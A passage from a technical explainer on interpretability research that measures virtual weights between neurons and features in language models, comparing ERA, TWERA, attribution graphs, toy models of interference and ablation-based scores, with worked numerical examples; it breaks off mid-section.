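The first part favours directions that affect few tokens, the second keeps *v* close to the original vector, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. After finding one direction, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel, ROTATE ignores the tokens that stood out in it and searches again. They repeated this 50 times per vector, and a combination of the channels had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original.

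The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model wrote texts that fitted a channel's description, and the researchers checked whether these texts activated the neuron more than other texts did. They did for 46–71% of channels, depending on the layer, compared with 33–49% of features from sparse autoencoders matched to the same neurons.

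The researchers also assigned each of a neuron's most activating texts to the channel that best matched the residual stream. Removing that channel from the gate vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing a different channel hardly changed the activation. This follows partly from how they assigned the texts, because the best-matching channel tends to contribute most to the neuron's input. But it shows that different parts of a read vector can account for a neuron's response to different texts.

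We could use channels to split a neuron-to-neuron weight into the terms of the double sum given earlier. In the example, this would show that 0.56 of the 0.602 comes from the legal directions. But a neuron writes all its output channels whenever it activates, as the researchers point out, so Korean text would still add 0.602 to the later neuron's input. To find out which kinds of text the connection responds to, we would also need the earlier neuron's input channels and an estimate of how often each one is active, which the weights don't contain.

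ROTATE also favours directions that stand out in the vocabulary. A direction that matters only to later MLP neurons might have no clear effect on any token, so the method could miss it. For the main tests, the researchers deliberately chose layers whose directions align well with the vocabulary.

The paper doesn't multiply the channels of one neuron by those of another, and it leaves interactions between components to future work. ROTATE therefore gives no evidence yet on which MLP-to-MLP connections a model uses. A researcher could start by choosing a large weight between two neurons, removing the output channel that accounts for most of it, and measuring the later neuron's activation on ordinary text. If the weights reflect how the model uses the legal channel, removing it should weaken the later neuron's response to legal text and leave its response to recipes about the same.

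## Ranking connections by how they are used

A large weight between two features has no effect on text where the earlier feature is inactive. Multiplying each weight by a statistic of activations recorded on a large sample of text accounts for this and takes little compute.

The idea builds on a formula that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda derived for transcoder features in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). As with neurons, an earlier feature *i* adds its activation times the weight, aᵢVⱼᵢ, to the input of a later feature *j*.

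The researchers wanted a weight that doesn't depend on the text, because single prompts can mislead. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, we can't tell from that prompt whether English surnames would activate it too. The researchers could tell from the weights for one layer 6 feature in GPT-2 small, whose largest weights from layer 0 came from one feature for Eastern European surnames and another for English surnames.

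This helped the researchers work out, without seeing any of the text, that a layer 8 feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. In nine such blind tests, they described five features correctly and two mostly correctly, and failed on the other two. The tests also used activations from the hidden prompts, so they don't show how well the researchers could have done with the weights alone.

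### Two scores

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, average the contribution over many tokens. They call the result expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA = Vⱼᵢ × E[aᵢ × 1(aⱼ > 0)]

E is the average over all tokens in the sample, and 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 when the later feature is active and 0 otherwise. They also credit this average to Dunefsky and colleagues, but the 2024 paper contains only the two factors.

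Because weak activations are often polysemantic, Ameisen and colleagues also define a target-weighted version (TWERA), in which tokens count more if the later feature is strongly active:

TWERA = Vⱼᵢ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

As an example, take a sample of 1,000 tokens and a later feature that promotes the names of games. It has an activation of 4 on five tokens, 1 on another five, and 0 on the rest, so E[aⱼ] is 0.025. Four earlier features have positive weights to it:

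| Earlier feature | Activation | Weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 2 on 20 tokens, never together with the later feature | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | 2 on the five tokens where the later feature is at 4 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| Advertising | 2 on the five tokens where the later feature is at 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| English prose | 6 on all 1,000 tokens | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.6 |

For chess, E[aᵢaⱼ] is 5 × 2 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.04, so TWERA is 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.025 = 0.8. The Korean feature has by far the largest weight, but both of its scores are zero. Chess and advertising have the same ERA, but TWERA is four times as high for chess. The English feature scores well on both despite its small weight, because it is always active.

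TWERA is also easier to compare across later features. If the game feature were active on ten tokens in a million instead of ten in a thousand, the ERA for chess would be a thousand times smaller, but its TWERA would stay the same. Both scores still depend on the arbitrary scale of the later feature, as does any score that multiplies a weight by the earlier feature's typical activation.

The scores work better for features, which are usually inactive and never negative, than for neurons. A gated neuron's activation can be negative, so E[aⱼ] may be close to zero, which would make TWERA meaningless. If two unrelated GPT-2 neurons are each active on 20% of tokens, they are active together on about 4%, so few weights between neurons would get a score of zero. This may be one reason Knittel and Pfister's activation-based ranking was only slightly better than the weights alone in the middle layers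 of several GPT-2 models.

### Unused weights in an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on 18L, an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. To get the weight between two features, they add up the vectors the earlier feature writes before the later feature reads, then take the dot product of the sum with the later feature's read vector. A weight from layer 3 to layer 10 combines what the earlier feature writes in layers 3 to 9, so it is less comparable to a neuron-to-neuron weight than a weight from an ordinary transcoder is.

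For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights connected it to features that were unrelated or hard to interpret. When the researchers ranked the connections by TWERA instead, many more of the top connections made sense. Two sensible connections from the original list remained, one with another game-name feature and one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. The researchers judged the connections by eye, and this is only one example.

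They also took 1,000 features that were active on addition problems, spread evenly across layers, and examined all their connections on about 150 million tokens. They counted a weight as unused if its two features were never active on the same token. Removing an unused positive weight would change nothing on those tokens, because the later feature is already inactive whenever the earlier one is active, and reducing its input can't activate it.

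Most of the smallest weights were unused, meaning they had no effect on any of 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of the largest positive weights were also unused, even beyond the 99.9999th percentile.

The researchers call this suggestive of interference but not conclusive, since the sample may have missed the tokens where the model uses these weights. In their largest transcoder for 18L, about 88 of 10 million features are active on an average token. An average feature is active on about 9 tokens in a million, so two unrelated ones would be active together about once in 13 billion tokens. The features in the sample may be more common than average, but 150 million tokens are probably too few to rule out rare uses.

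### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The coactivation counts are all from 18L. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, Ameisen and colleagues reduced interference by studying fewer features. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept the features that were active on at least ten of those sums, and looked at the unadjusted weights between those features. Most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had positive weights to features for sums ending in 5.

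This is better evidence than the game example, because the researchers could plot each feature's activation on every sum instead of guessing its meaning from a few texts. There is also a mathematical reason to expect connections between MLP layers here. Suppose attention brings separate information about the two numbers to the equals sign, and a feature there activates when the two contributions add up to more than a threshold. If the feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the four contributions add up to more than twice the threshold. The same four contributions make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must also respond to at least one of those. A feature that responds to every sum that equals 5 and to no others therefore needs input from an earlier MLP layer.

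The researchers also changed features while the model was calculating 36 + 59. When they set the features for a first number ending in 6 to the negative of their usual values, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Doing the same to the features for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to 6. These experiments support the last-digit pathway as a whole, but they don't test individual weights.

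### Where the scores fail

Averages understate connections that rarely matter. In Haiku, features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. Suppose one kind of harm accounts for 1% of a harmful-request feature's total activation, and the feature for that kind contributes 5 to its input each time. The connection's TWERA is then 0.05, compared with 0.6 for the English feature in the table, even though the specific feature contributes over eight times as much when it is active. We could average only over tokens where both features are active, but the score for a rare pair might then depend on a single token.

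Inhibition is a more serious problem, because a connection that always turns off its target gets a score of zero. Suppose a later feature receives 4 from its other inputs, and the earlier feature has an activation of 3. With a weight of −0.5, the later feature stays active at 2.5 and the connection gets a negative score. With a weight of −2, the later feature's total input falls to −2, so it becomes inactive and the token doesn't count toward the score.

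Haiku has a circuit like this, in which features for well-known people and things suppress features that are active when the model can't answer a question. The researchers found it by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A more general search could look for tokens where the later feature is inactive but would be active without the earlier one's contribution. That would require recording the inputs of inactive features, and almost all features are inactive on any given token.

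High scores can mislead too. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights in 18L had a high TWERA, so the score does more than remove large interference weights. Interference weights can also get a positive score. For instance, a Korean recipe would activate both the Korean and recipes features from the earlier example, giving the accidental weight of 0.1 between them a positive score.

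ERA and TWERA also don't measure what happens after the later feature receives its input. A third feature may cancel the later feature's output, or the prediction may not depend on that output. To find out whether a weight affects the prediction, we have to ablate it or estimate its effectiveness, for example with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output distribution is to small changes.

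The scores also depend on the sample of text, so a connection that scores zero on one sample may be important on another. The chess connection, for example, would score close to zero on computer code. A ranking is therefore only meaningful together with a description of the sample.

Finally, the features may not behave like the model. Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that activated at 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced all earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had lost much of the distinction, so any score based on their weights would also lose it.

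Despite these problems, both scores are cheap enough to be practical, and Olah and colleagues compared them with other heuristics in toy models.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

We can avoid unused connections by looking at a single prompt, which Olah and colleagues say was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run the model on a prompt and fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from that run. They also add the transcoder's reconstruction errors as constants. The input to each active feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier active features, token embeddings and these errors. An earlier feature's contribution is its activation times a weight that includes paths through attention heads.

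Inactive features don't appear in the graph, so unused weights don't either. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, but 88 active features form fewer than 4,000. Accidental weights between active features remain, and connections between token positions can bring the number of connections to millions even for a short prompt. The researchers therefore remove parts of the graph that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes and one in 500 connections, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

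The graphs were tested on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring the change in later features. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.72. This is encouraging, but it partly follows from the method. Direct effects are almost certain to match when attention patterns stay fixed, so the test is more informative about longer paths.

Per-prompt graphs also leave out suppressed features, unless researchers already suspect which ones matter and add them. They don't explain attention patterns either. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", but didn't show why Haiku chose that option.

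### Circuits made of neurons

Attribution graphs can be built from ordinary MLP neurons, without transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits of these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 of them. They used RelP, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. A single backward pass through this simplified model gives every neuron a score, which is its activation times the gradient of the output being studied. For pairs of sentences, the method replaces the activation with the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences.

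RelP also gives a direct connection strength for a pair of gated neurons, which needs two virtual weights. It holds the normalisation scale fixed, treats the gate's nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant, and splits the credit for the product equally between the gate and the linear input. If an earlier neuron supplies 60% of a later neuron's gate input and 20% of its linear input, it gets credit for 40% of the later neuron's activation. These percentages depend on the two virtual weights and apply only to the current prompt.

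The main test was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". The researchers used four types of sentence, with 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. They replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 when all neurons are at their averages and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the circuit itself, which should remove the preference.

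About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both measures, about as many as with sparse autoencoder features. The same neuron at two token positions counts twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. The circuits were this small because of the choice of neurons and of attribution method. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as their "neurons", which made circuits about 100 times larger. Many had also used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. With that method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

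This seems to conflict with a result from Dunefsky and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Keeping a handful of transcoder features in one layer recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. But they chose the neurons whose activations varied most, rather than those with the most influence on the answer. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoders, not transcoders. It is still an open question whether neurons or transcoder features give smaller circuits when both are selected by the same method.

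Small circuits aren't necessarily easy to understand. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores in the chat version of the model. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of any group except "state" could change the model's top answer to one that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. These 23 neurons clearly matter, but the researchers picked them for their descriptions, so we can infer little from them about the other 234.

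### Sparse circuits and dense weights

Each prompt could use very few of a model's connections even if every connection mattered on some prompt. A circuit of 200 neurons contains at most 19,900 pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, almost all of them connected by a non-zero weight. That is enough for five million circuits of this size with no shared connections.

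The connections within a circuit can also be dense. When Arora and colleagues selected connections instead of neurons, they started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections, or roughly 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. The paper describes this as 10% of the candidates, though 100,000 is 20% of the 500,000 it gives as the maximum. The large number of connections per neuron fits Knittel and Pfister's finding that most neurons depend on many moderate weights. Direct connections gave better results than ones that included paths through other MLP neurons, which gives some support for using direct weights as a starting point.

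The test also leaves out much of what the dense weights do. Neurons outside the circuit keep their average activations, so their constant contributions still reach the neurons inside it. The score depends only on the difference between two verb forms, so a connection that makes the model predict a verb, and raises both forms equally, can be essential to the sentence without appearing in the circuit.

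## Testing the scores where the right answer is known

Nobody knows which connections a language model should have, so it is hard to check whether TWERA or any other score finds the right ones. Olah and colleagues therefore built toy models where the right answer was known. They chose the weights of a simple circuit, trained a small network to carry out that circuit through too few dimensions, and compared the network's weights with the circuit's.

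### Compressing a known circuit

The simplest circuit copies each feature to its own output. Its ideal weights form the identity matrix, with a 1 from every feature to its own output and a 0 to all other outputs. The toy network has to do this for 100 features with only 20 dimensions in between:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of W is the direction *wᵢ* that feature *i* adds to *h*, and output *i* reads the same direction. If we think of *h* as the residual stream, each feature has a write vector and a read vector that happen to be equal. Substituting the first line into the second gives y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the virtual weights are

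U = WᵀW

and the weight between features *i* and *j* is wᵢ · wⱼ. This is the same network that Elhage and colleagues used in 2022 to study how features share dimensions. Only the interpretation is new, since it now serves as a model of connections between features.

U has rank at most 20, so it can't equal the identity matrix, which has rank 100. If all 100 useful weights are 1, the root mean square of the other 9,900 is at least 0.20, by the lower bound given earlier. Each feature is active on 2% of inputs, so on average only two are active at once, and few of those 9,900 weights matter on any one input.

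The identity circuit is too easy a test because its useful weights stand apart from the rest, whereas those of the base64 feature in a real model overlap with interference. Olah and colleagues therefore tried a more complex circuit, y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a matrix they chose and every entry of v is −0.1. They divided 128 features into eight groups of 16 and allowed connections only within a group. Each allowed connection had a 10% chance of being non-zero, with a strength between 0 and 1, so A has about 205 non-zero weights out of 16,384, or fewer than two per output.

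A isn't symmetric, so the network needs different directions for writing and reading:

h = W_down x

y = ReLU(W_up h + b)

The virtual weights are now U = W_up W_down, which is closer to the case of two MLP layers, and they pass through 16 dimensions. Each feature is active on 30% of inputs, so about 38 are active at once, more than twice the number of dimensions. This is much more crowded than the identity toy model.

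Finding a suitable A was hard. With some choices, two training runs always ended in the same arrangement of features, so comparing them revealed nothing. With others, the runs ended in two different arrangements, with individual weights fully present in one and absent from the other. The block structure helped avoid the first problem.

### Two definitions of interference

One definition compares each weight with its ideal value. If U* holds the ideal weights, then

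U = U* + interference

and the interference in a weight is simply the difference. In the toy models, U* is the identity matrix or A. In a real model we would have to estimate it, for instance by giving every pair of features its own adjustable weight and training these weights without the bottleneck.

The other definition uses the loss. We set one virtual weight to zero, leave everything else alone, and measure how much the loss rises:

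ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = L(with Uᵢⱼ = 0) − L(original)

A weight is useful if ΔL is clearly positive, and interference if ΔL is negative or close to zero.

The two definitions can disagree even when only one feature is active. Suppose it is active at 1, there is no bias, and we measure the squared error of one output:

| Ideal weight | Observed weight | Difference | Error with the weight | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
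| 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 |

All three weights are 0.3 away from their ideal values. Judged by the loss, the weight of 0.7 is very useful and the other two are harmful. But the circuit needs the connection in the second row, which is just too strong, at 0.5 instead of 0.2. Removing a weight that is too strong lowers the error whenever the weight is more than twice its ideal value.

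The reverse can happen when features occur together. Suppose an output should equal feature 1 and ignore feature 2, but the observed weights are 0.6 and 0.3. Each feature has a value of 1 when active. Of ten inputs, eight activate both features, one activates only feature 1, and one activates only feature 2. The mean squared error is 0.033. Removing the weight from feature 2, whose ideal value is zero, raises the error to 0.144, because that weight was compensating for the weak connection from feature 1.

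Neither definition seems wrong to me in principle, but one describes what the circuit should have been and the other what the trained model depends on.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the loss definition because that definition sorts the weights a model has, without requiring a search for hidden ideal ones.

Both definitions require a lot of computation in a large model. With ten million features, one full matrix of ideal weights would contain 100 trillion adjustable weights, and the ablation definition would require as many separate ablations. The ideal weights are also hard to determine. If we train several expanded matrices at once, the model may use the new capacity to learn different features, or connections that the compressed model did not represent. Olah and colleagues suggest that, in practice, one might keep the existing virtual weights and learn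 which of them to switch off, with a small penalty for each one that stays on.

### What the trained weights look like

The identity toy's histogram resembles the ones Bricken and colleagues made for a language model, but it pools the weights of all features and colours them by ΔL. Each language-model histogram covers a single feature and colours tokens by whether they fit the researchers' interpretation of it. A useful weight that didn't fit the interpretation would therefore count as interference in the language model but not in the toy.

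In the toy model with 128 features, useful and harmful weights overlap in size, as they do for base64, so Shi and colleagues conclude that no size threshold can separate them. The learned weights also tend to be smaller than the ideal weights in A. As we saw earlier, smaller weights can reduce the total error.

The resemblance also depends on stopping the identity toy's training early, and Olah and colleagues found no version of the larger toy that kept all the patterns they wanted after full training. Fully trained identity toys look different. When features are active on 25% of inputs, their directions form pentagons, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, every interference weight within a pentagon is either 0.31 or −0.81. When features are active on 0.1% of inputs, the arrangement is less tidy, but no interference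 weight exceeds a ceiling. A negative bias the size of the ceiling would remove the interference from any single feature active at 1, which may be why the ceiling exists.

The similar histograms are weaker evidence because the researchers chose the settings, including early stopping, to produce them. The toy models can still be useful, since language models may not be fully converged either.

### Comparing the cheap scores

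Olah and colleagues compared four scores that don't require ablating each weight: the size of the weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often the connection is active. They counted a weight as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They also ranked the weights by this change in loss, ΔL, to show the best possible result.

The first two measures were precision and recall. Precision is the share of selected weights that are real, and recall is the share of real weights that the score selects. But recall counts all real weights equally, whatever the size of their effect. Suppose there are ten real weights, two with a ΔL of 0.04 and eight with a ΔL of 0.0025. A score that selects only the two large ones has perfect precision but a recall of 20%, even though those two account for 80% of the total effect. Selecting only the eight small ones also gives perfect precision and raises recall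 to 80%, but those eight account for just 20% of the effect.

For this reason, the researchers prefer to plot precision against "loss gain", the sum of ΔL over the selected weights. They found the scores that take little compute much more promising by this measure than by recall. They present the results as curves and don't recommend one score over the others. The result is encouraging for finding a circuit's main connections, but it offers little help with the many small ones.

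The toy model with 128 features is also a poor test of what ERA and TWERA add to the weight itself. Its inputs are independent and equally common, with an average activation of 0.15. If an input has no influence on an output, the TWERA of their connection is 0.15 times its weight. TWERA moved an unused connection down the list for the Korean feature in the earlier example, but it can't do so here because every input is sometimes active together with every output that is ever active. In a language model, most pairs of features are never active together, so both scores can move many more unused connections down the list.

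Another limitation is that A has no negative entries, so the circuit has no inhibitory connections. We therefore can't use it to measure how often the scores miss such connections, which was one of their main weaknesses.

Loss gain also has a problem, because it adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time. Suppose an output should be 1, and two features that always occur together contribute 0.4 and −0.4 to it. Removing either weight alone causes a squared error of 0.16, so both appear useful. Their combined loss gain is 0.32, but removing both weights causes no error.

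### Choosing weights together

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, avoid this problem by testing many weights at once. Their method gives each weight a learned score. At each training step, it chooses a random budget *k*, the number of weights to keep, and multiplies weight *i* by

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where *sᵢ* is the weight's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant *c* is the same for all weights and makes the multipliers add up to *k*. The method then computes the loss and adjusts the scores to reduce it.

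For example, suppose four weights have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. With a budget of two, *c* is 0 and the multipliers are about 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. With a budget of one, *c* is about −2.1 and the multipliers fall to about 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. The order stays the same, so one set of scores has to work for every budget. A weight gets a high score if the model needs it even when few others remain.

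The researchers rebuilt the toy model with 128 features, this time keeping W_down fixed at its starting values because this reproduced the original patterns most reliably. They then compared the four scores that take little compute with their own method and with expected gradients, which scales the weights down by a random factor, measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight, and averages the results. The last two methods are closely related, since a single step of Matryoshka training is equivalent on average to a form of integrated gradients.

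Both clearly outperformed the scores that use only weights and activations, but they had the advantage of also using the correct outputs. Expected gradients were best at finding the important weights in A. When the researchers plotted precision against ΔL, both methods were almost as good as ranking the weights by ΔL itself.

In the most informative test, Arora and colleagues kept only the top *k* weights, set the others to zero, and measured the loss on test data. The Matryoshka scores gave the cleanest curve. Removing some of the lowest-ranked weights brought the loss below that of the complete toy model, so the method had ranked harmful weights near the bottom. The other methods didn't order the interference weights as well.

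Deleting weights improves the network, even though training has already optimised it, because the filtered matrix no longer has to pass through 16 dimensions. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the virtual weights are 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Setting the six negative weights to zero gives the identity matrix, which copies all three features perfectly but has a rank of 3, so no choice of directions in a plane could produce it. We therefore couldn't get the same improvement by editing W_up and W_down, and the lower loss doesn't mean that the toy was badly trained.

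The method needs a score for every virtual weight, which is easy for 16,384 weights but impractical for trillions. Arora and colleagues also apply it to language models, where they rank MLP neurons, attention heads and connections between whole components, but not virtual weights between individual neurons or features. The method could still be useful for a small group of features that researchers already suspect of forming a circuit.

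### Shared weights, correlated features and unusual inputs

The ideal weights would be easier to recover if the compressed weights were a sum of contributions, one from each connection. Olah's 2023 note assumed this, but Olah and colleagues now doubt it. Suppose a circuit has to double two features that are never active together, using only one dimension for both. The model can store them in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, multiply *h* by 2, and read the outputs as ReLU(2h) and ReLU(−2h). Each connection needs a weight of 2 along this dimension, and the two features share that weight, so the correct compressed weight is 2. Adding the contributions would give 4 and make both outputs twice as large as they should be.

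Features that are not exactly opposite share weights only in part, as in the toy model with 128 features. The researchers suggest that compressed weights may behave more like a maximum than a sum in such cases. That would be a problem for compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering many sparse values from fewer measurements, because it requires the measurements to depend linearly on the values.

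It may also be a problem for attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to split a network's parameters into a sum of simpler mechanisms. The method found the right mechanisms in several toy models, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether it can separate a circuit from a known amount of interference.

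Correlations between features complicate matters further. In another toy model, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features and activated two random features at a time, always from the same set. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Like the exactly opposite directions described earlier, these large negative weights would stand out in a comparison with random directions, although they do the model little harm.

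When features tend to occur together, interference can even be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference. In the extreme case, two features always have the same activation. A model can then store both in one direction and set all four virtual weights to 0.5. Each output is half of one feature plus half of the other, which equals the correct value, although half of it comes from a weight that would be zero in the identity circuit. The paper finds that a narrow bottleneck and a penalty on large weights push even networks with a ReLU towards such solutions, because these solutions need smaller weights.

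ΔL is also an average over ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show how much interference weights contribute to adversarial examples. In the toy with 100 features and 20 dimensions, a typical unwanted weight is around 0.16 in size if the weights follow a normal curve with the minimum spread. About 50 features have positive weights to a given output, and raising each of those features by 0.05 would add about 0.4 to that output. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a toy of the same size to argue that more superposition makes a network less robust to adversarial examples, and that making the network more robust reduces superposition.

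### A disputed toy with too few neurons

These toy models compress features into a vector and read them out again. They have no hidden layer of neurons, so they can't show what happens when an MLP layer has to compute more functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues designed a toy model that seemed to do this. Its 50 neurons have to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, and they read from and write to a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the others would have an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss and treated all features about equally. But Braun and colleagues suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than a network computing in superposition should.

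Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to the residual stream. The toy assigns each input a random direction, and these directions overlap slightly, with cosines that have a standard deviation of about 0.03. A little of each input therefore leaks into the other outputs before the neurons do anything. The researchers show that training the neurons in this toy is equivalent to training them alone on the target

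y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix that describes how to correct the leaks. The neurons can lower the loss by making some of these corrections, without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

Several tests support this explanation. Without M, the network's loss on sparse inputs was no lower than 0.0833. When the researchers replaced M with random matrices, the loss fell as the size of the matrices' entries increased, up to about 0.03. When they took a network trained with M and continued its training without M, its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution. The neurons' read and write vectors also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by M.

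The researchers also beat the simple solution with weights built from M alone, though these didn't match the trained network's loss or closely resemble its weights. That gap justifies the "probably" in the paper's title. Still, there is strong evidence that the advantage depends on M, so a method shouldn't be judged by whether it finds 100 separate computations in this toy model.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) offers a replacement toy model. Heimersheim worked on all three papers. The new model has no residual connection, so nothing leaks, and it is trained to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This favours a network that approximates every feature over one that ignores half of them. A network with errors of 0 on half the features and 1 on the rest has an average squared error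 of 0.5, which beats the 0.56 of a network with an error of 0.75 on every feature. When the errors are raised to the fourth power, the first network still averages 0.5, but the second averages 0.32.

When trained on squared errors, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the errors, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a solution that computes only half of them. Each feature activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activations to another feature's neurons, the second feature's output was always the strongest.

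The input weights in this network fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02, so a threshold on size would find every intended connection from a feature to a neuron. But these weights are ordinary parameters, not products of weights taken through a narrow residual stream, and the network has only one hidden layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use it to test parameter decomposition methods. To test neuron-to-neuron weights in the same way, we would need a version with two hidden layers and a bottleneck between them, and the researchers leave open whether a deeper network would still learn to compute in superposition.

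## Measuring which connections help or harm a trained model

We can test a connection in a trained language model by removing it and seeing whether the model's predictions get worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, did this for a transformer small enough that they could write out all of its virtual weights. Their model has only one layer, so none of their results measures a connection between two MLP layers. But the weights they studied also pass through a crowded residual stream, and much of their method would apply to a model with two MLP layers.

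### The model and its 331 million virtual weights

The transformer has 2.9 million parameters, about 2.1 million of them in the embedding and output matrices. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream, one attention layer with four heads, and one MLP layer with 1,024 ReLU neurons. It reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 4,096. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and stopped while its loss was still falling. The model has no biases or normalisation, so every path between two components is a fixed product of matrices.

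Because the MLP neurons are probably polysemantic, the researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP layer. The features use a JumpReLU, which returns zero up to a learned threshold and passes on larger inputs unchanged. The transcoder doesn't imitate the layer perfectly, so they add its error on each token back to the output, which makes the expanded model's predictions exactly the same as the original's.

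The expanded model has 5,120 inputs, one for each token in the vocabulary and one for each position in the text. Its outputs are the 4,096 scores for the next token, called logits. Six families of virtual weights connect the inputs, features and logits:

| Family | What one weight connects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | An input token or position to a logit | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → features | An input token or position to a feature | 21.0 million |
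| Features → logits | A feature to a logit | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | An attended token or position to a logit, through one head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens → OV → features | An attended token or position to a feature, through one head | 83.9 million |
| QK | Two tokens or positions, setting how strongly a head attends from one to the other | 104.9 million |

The total is 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. A weight between two MLP layers would start from an MLP write vector, like the weights from features to logits, and end at an MLP read vector, like the weights from tokens to features.

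### Measuring a weight into one logit

The researchers measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, the same ΔL used for the toy models.

Suppose a source with activation *a* has a weight *V* to the logit of token *j*. It adds δ = aV to that logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the results. If *pⱼ* is the probability of token *j*, removing the weight multiplies that sum by

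r = 1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−δ))

We can measure the difference between the old and new probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical. Here it equals pⱼδ + log r, which is close to ½δ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) when δ is small. Averaging this approximation over a large sample of text gives

effectiveness = ½V² E[a² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

The factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is close to zero when the model is almost certain that token *j* will or won't come next. A large weight can therefore have little effect if other inputs have already made its token unlikely. The average doesn't contain *V*, so one pass through the text is enough to score every weight of this kind. The researchers used 537 million tokens.

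For helpfulness, we also need to know which token actually came next. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Removing the weight changes it by

δ + log r if token *j* came next, and log r if it didn't

Helpfulness is the average of this change. For example, take δ = 1 and pⱼ = 0.2. Then log r is −0.135, so removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 when token *j* comes next and lowers it by 0.135 when it doesn't. The result depends on how often the token comes next in these contexts:

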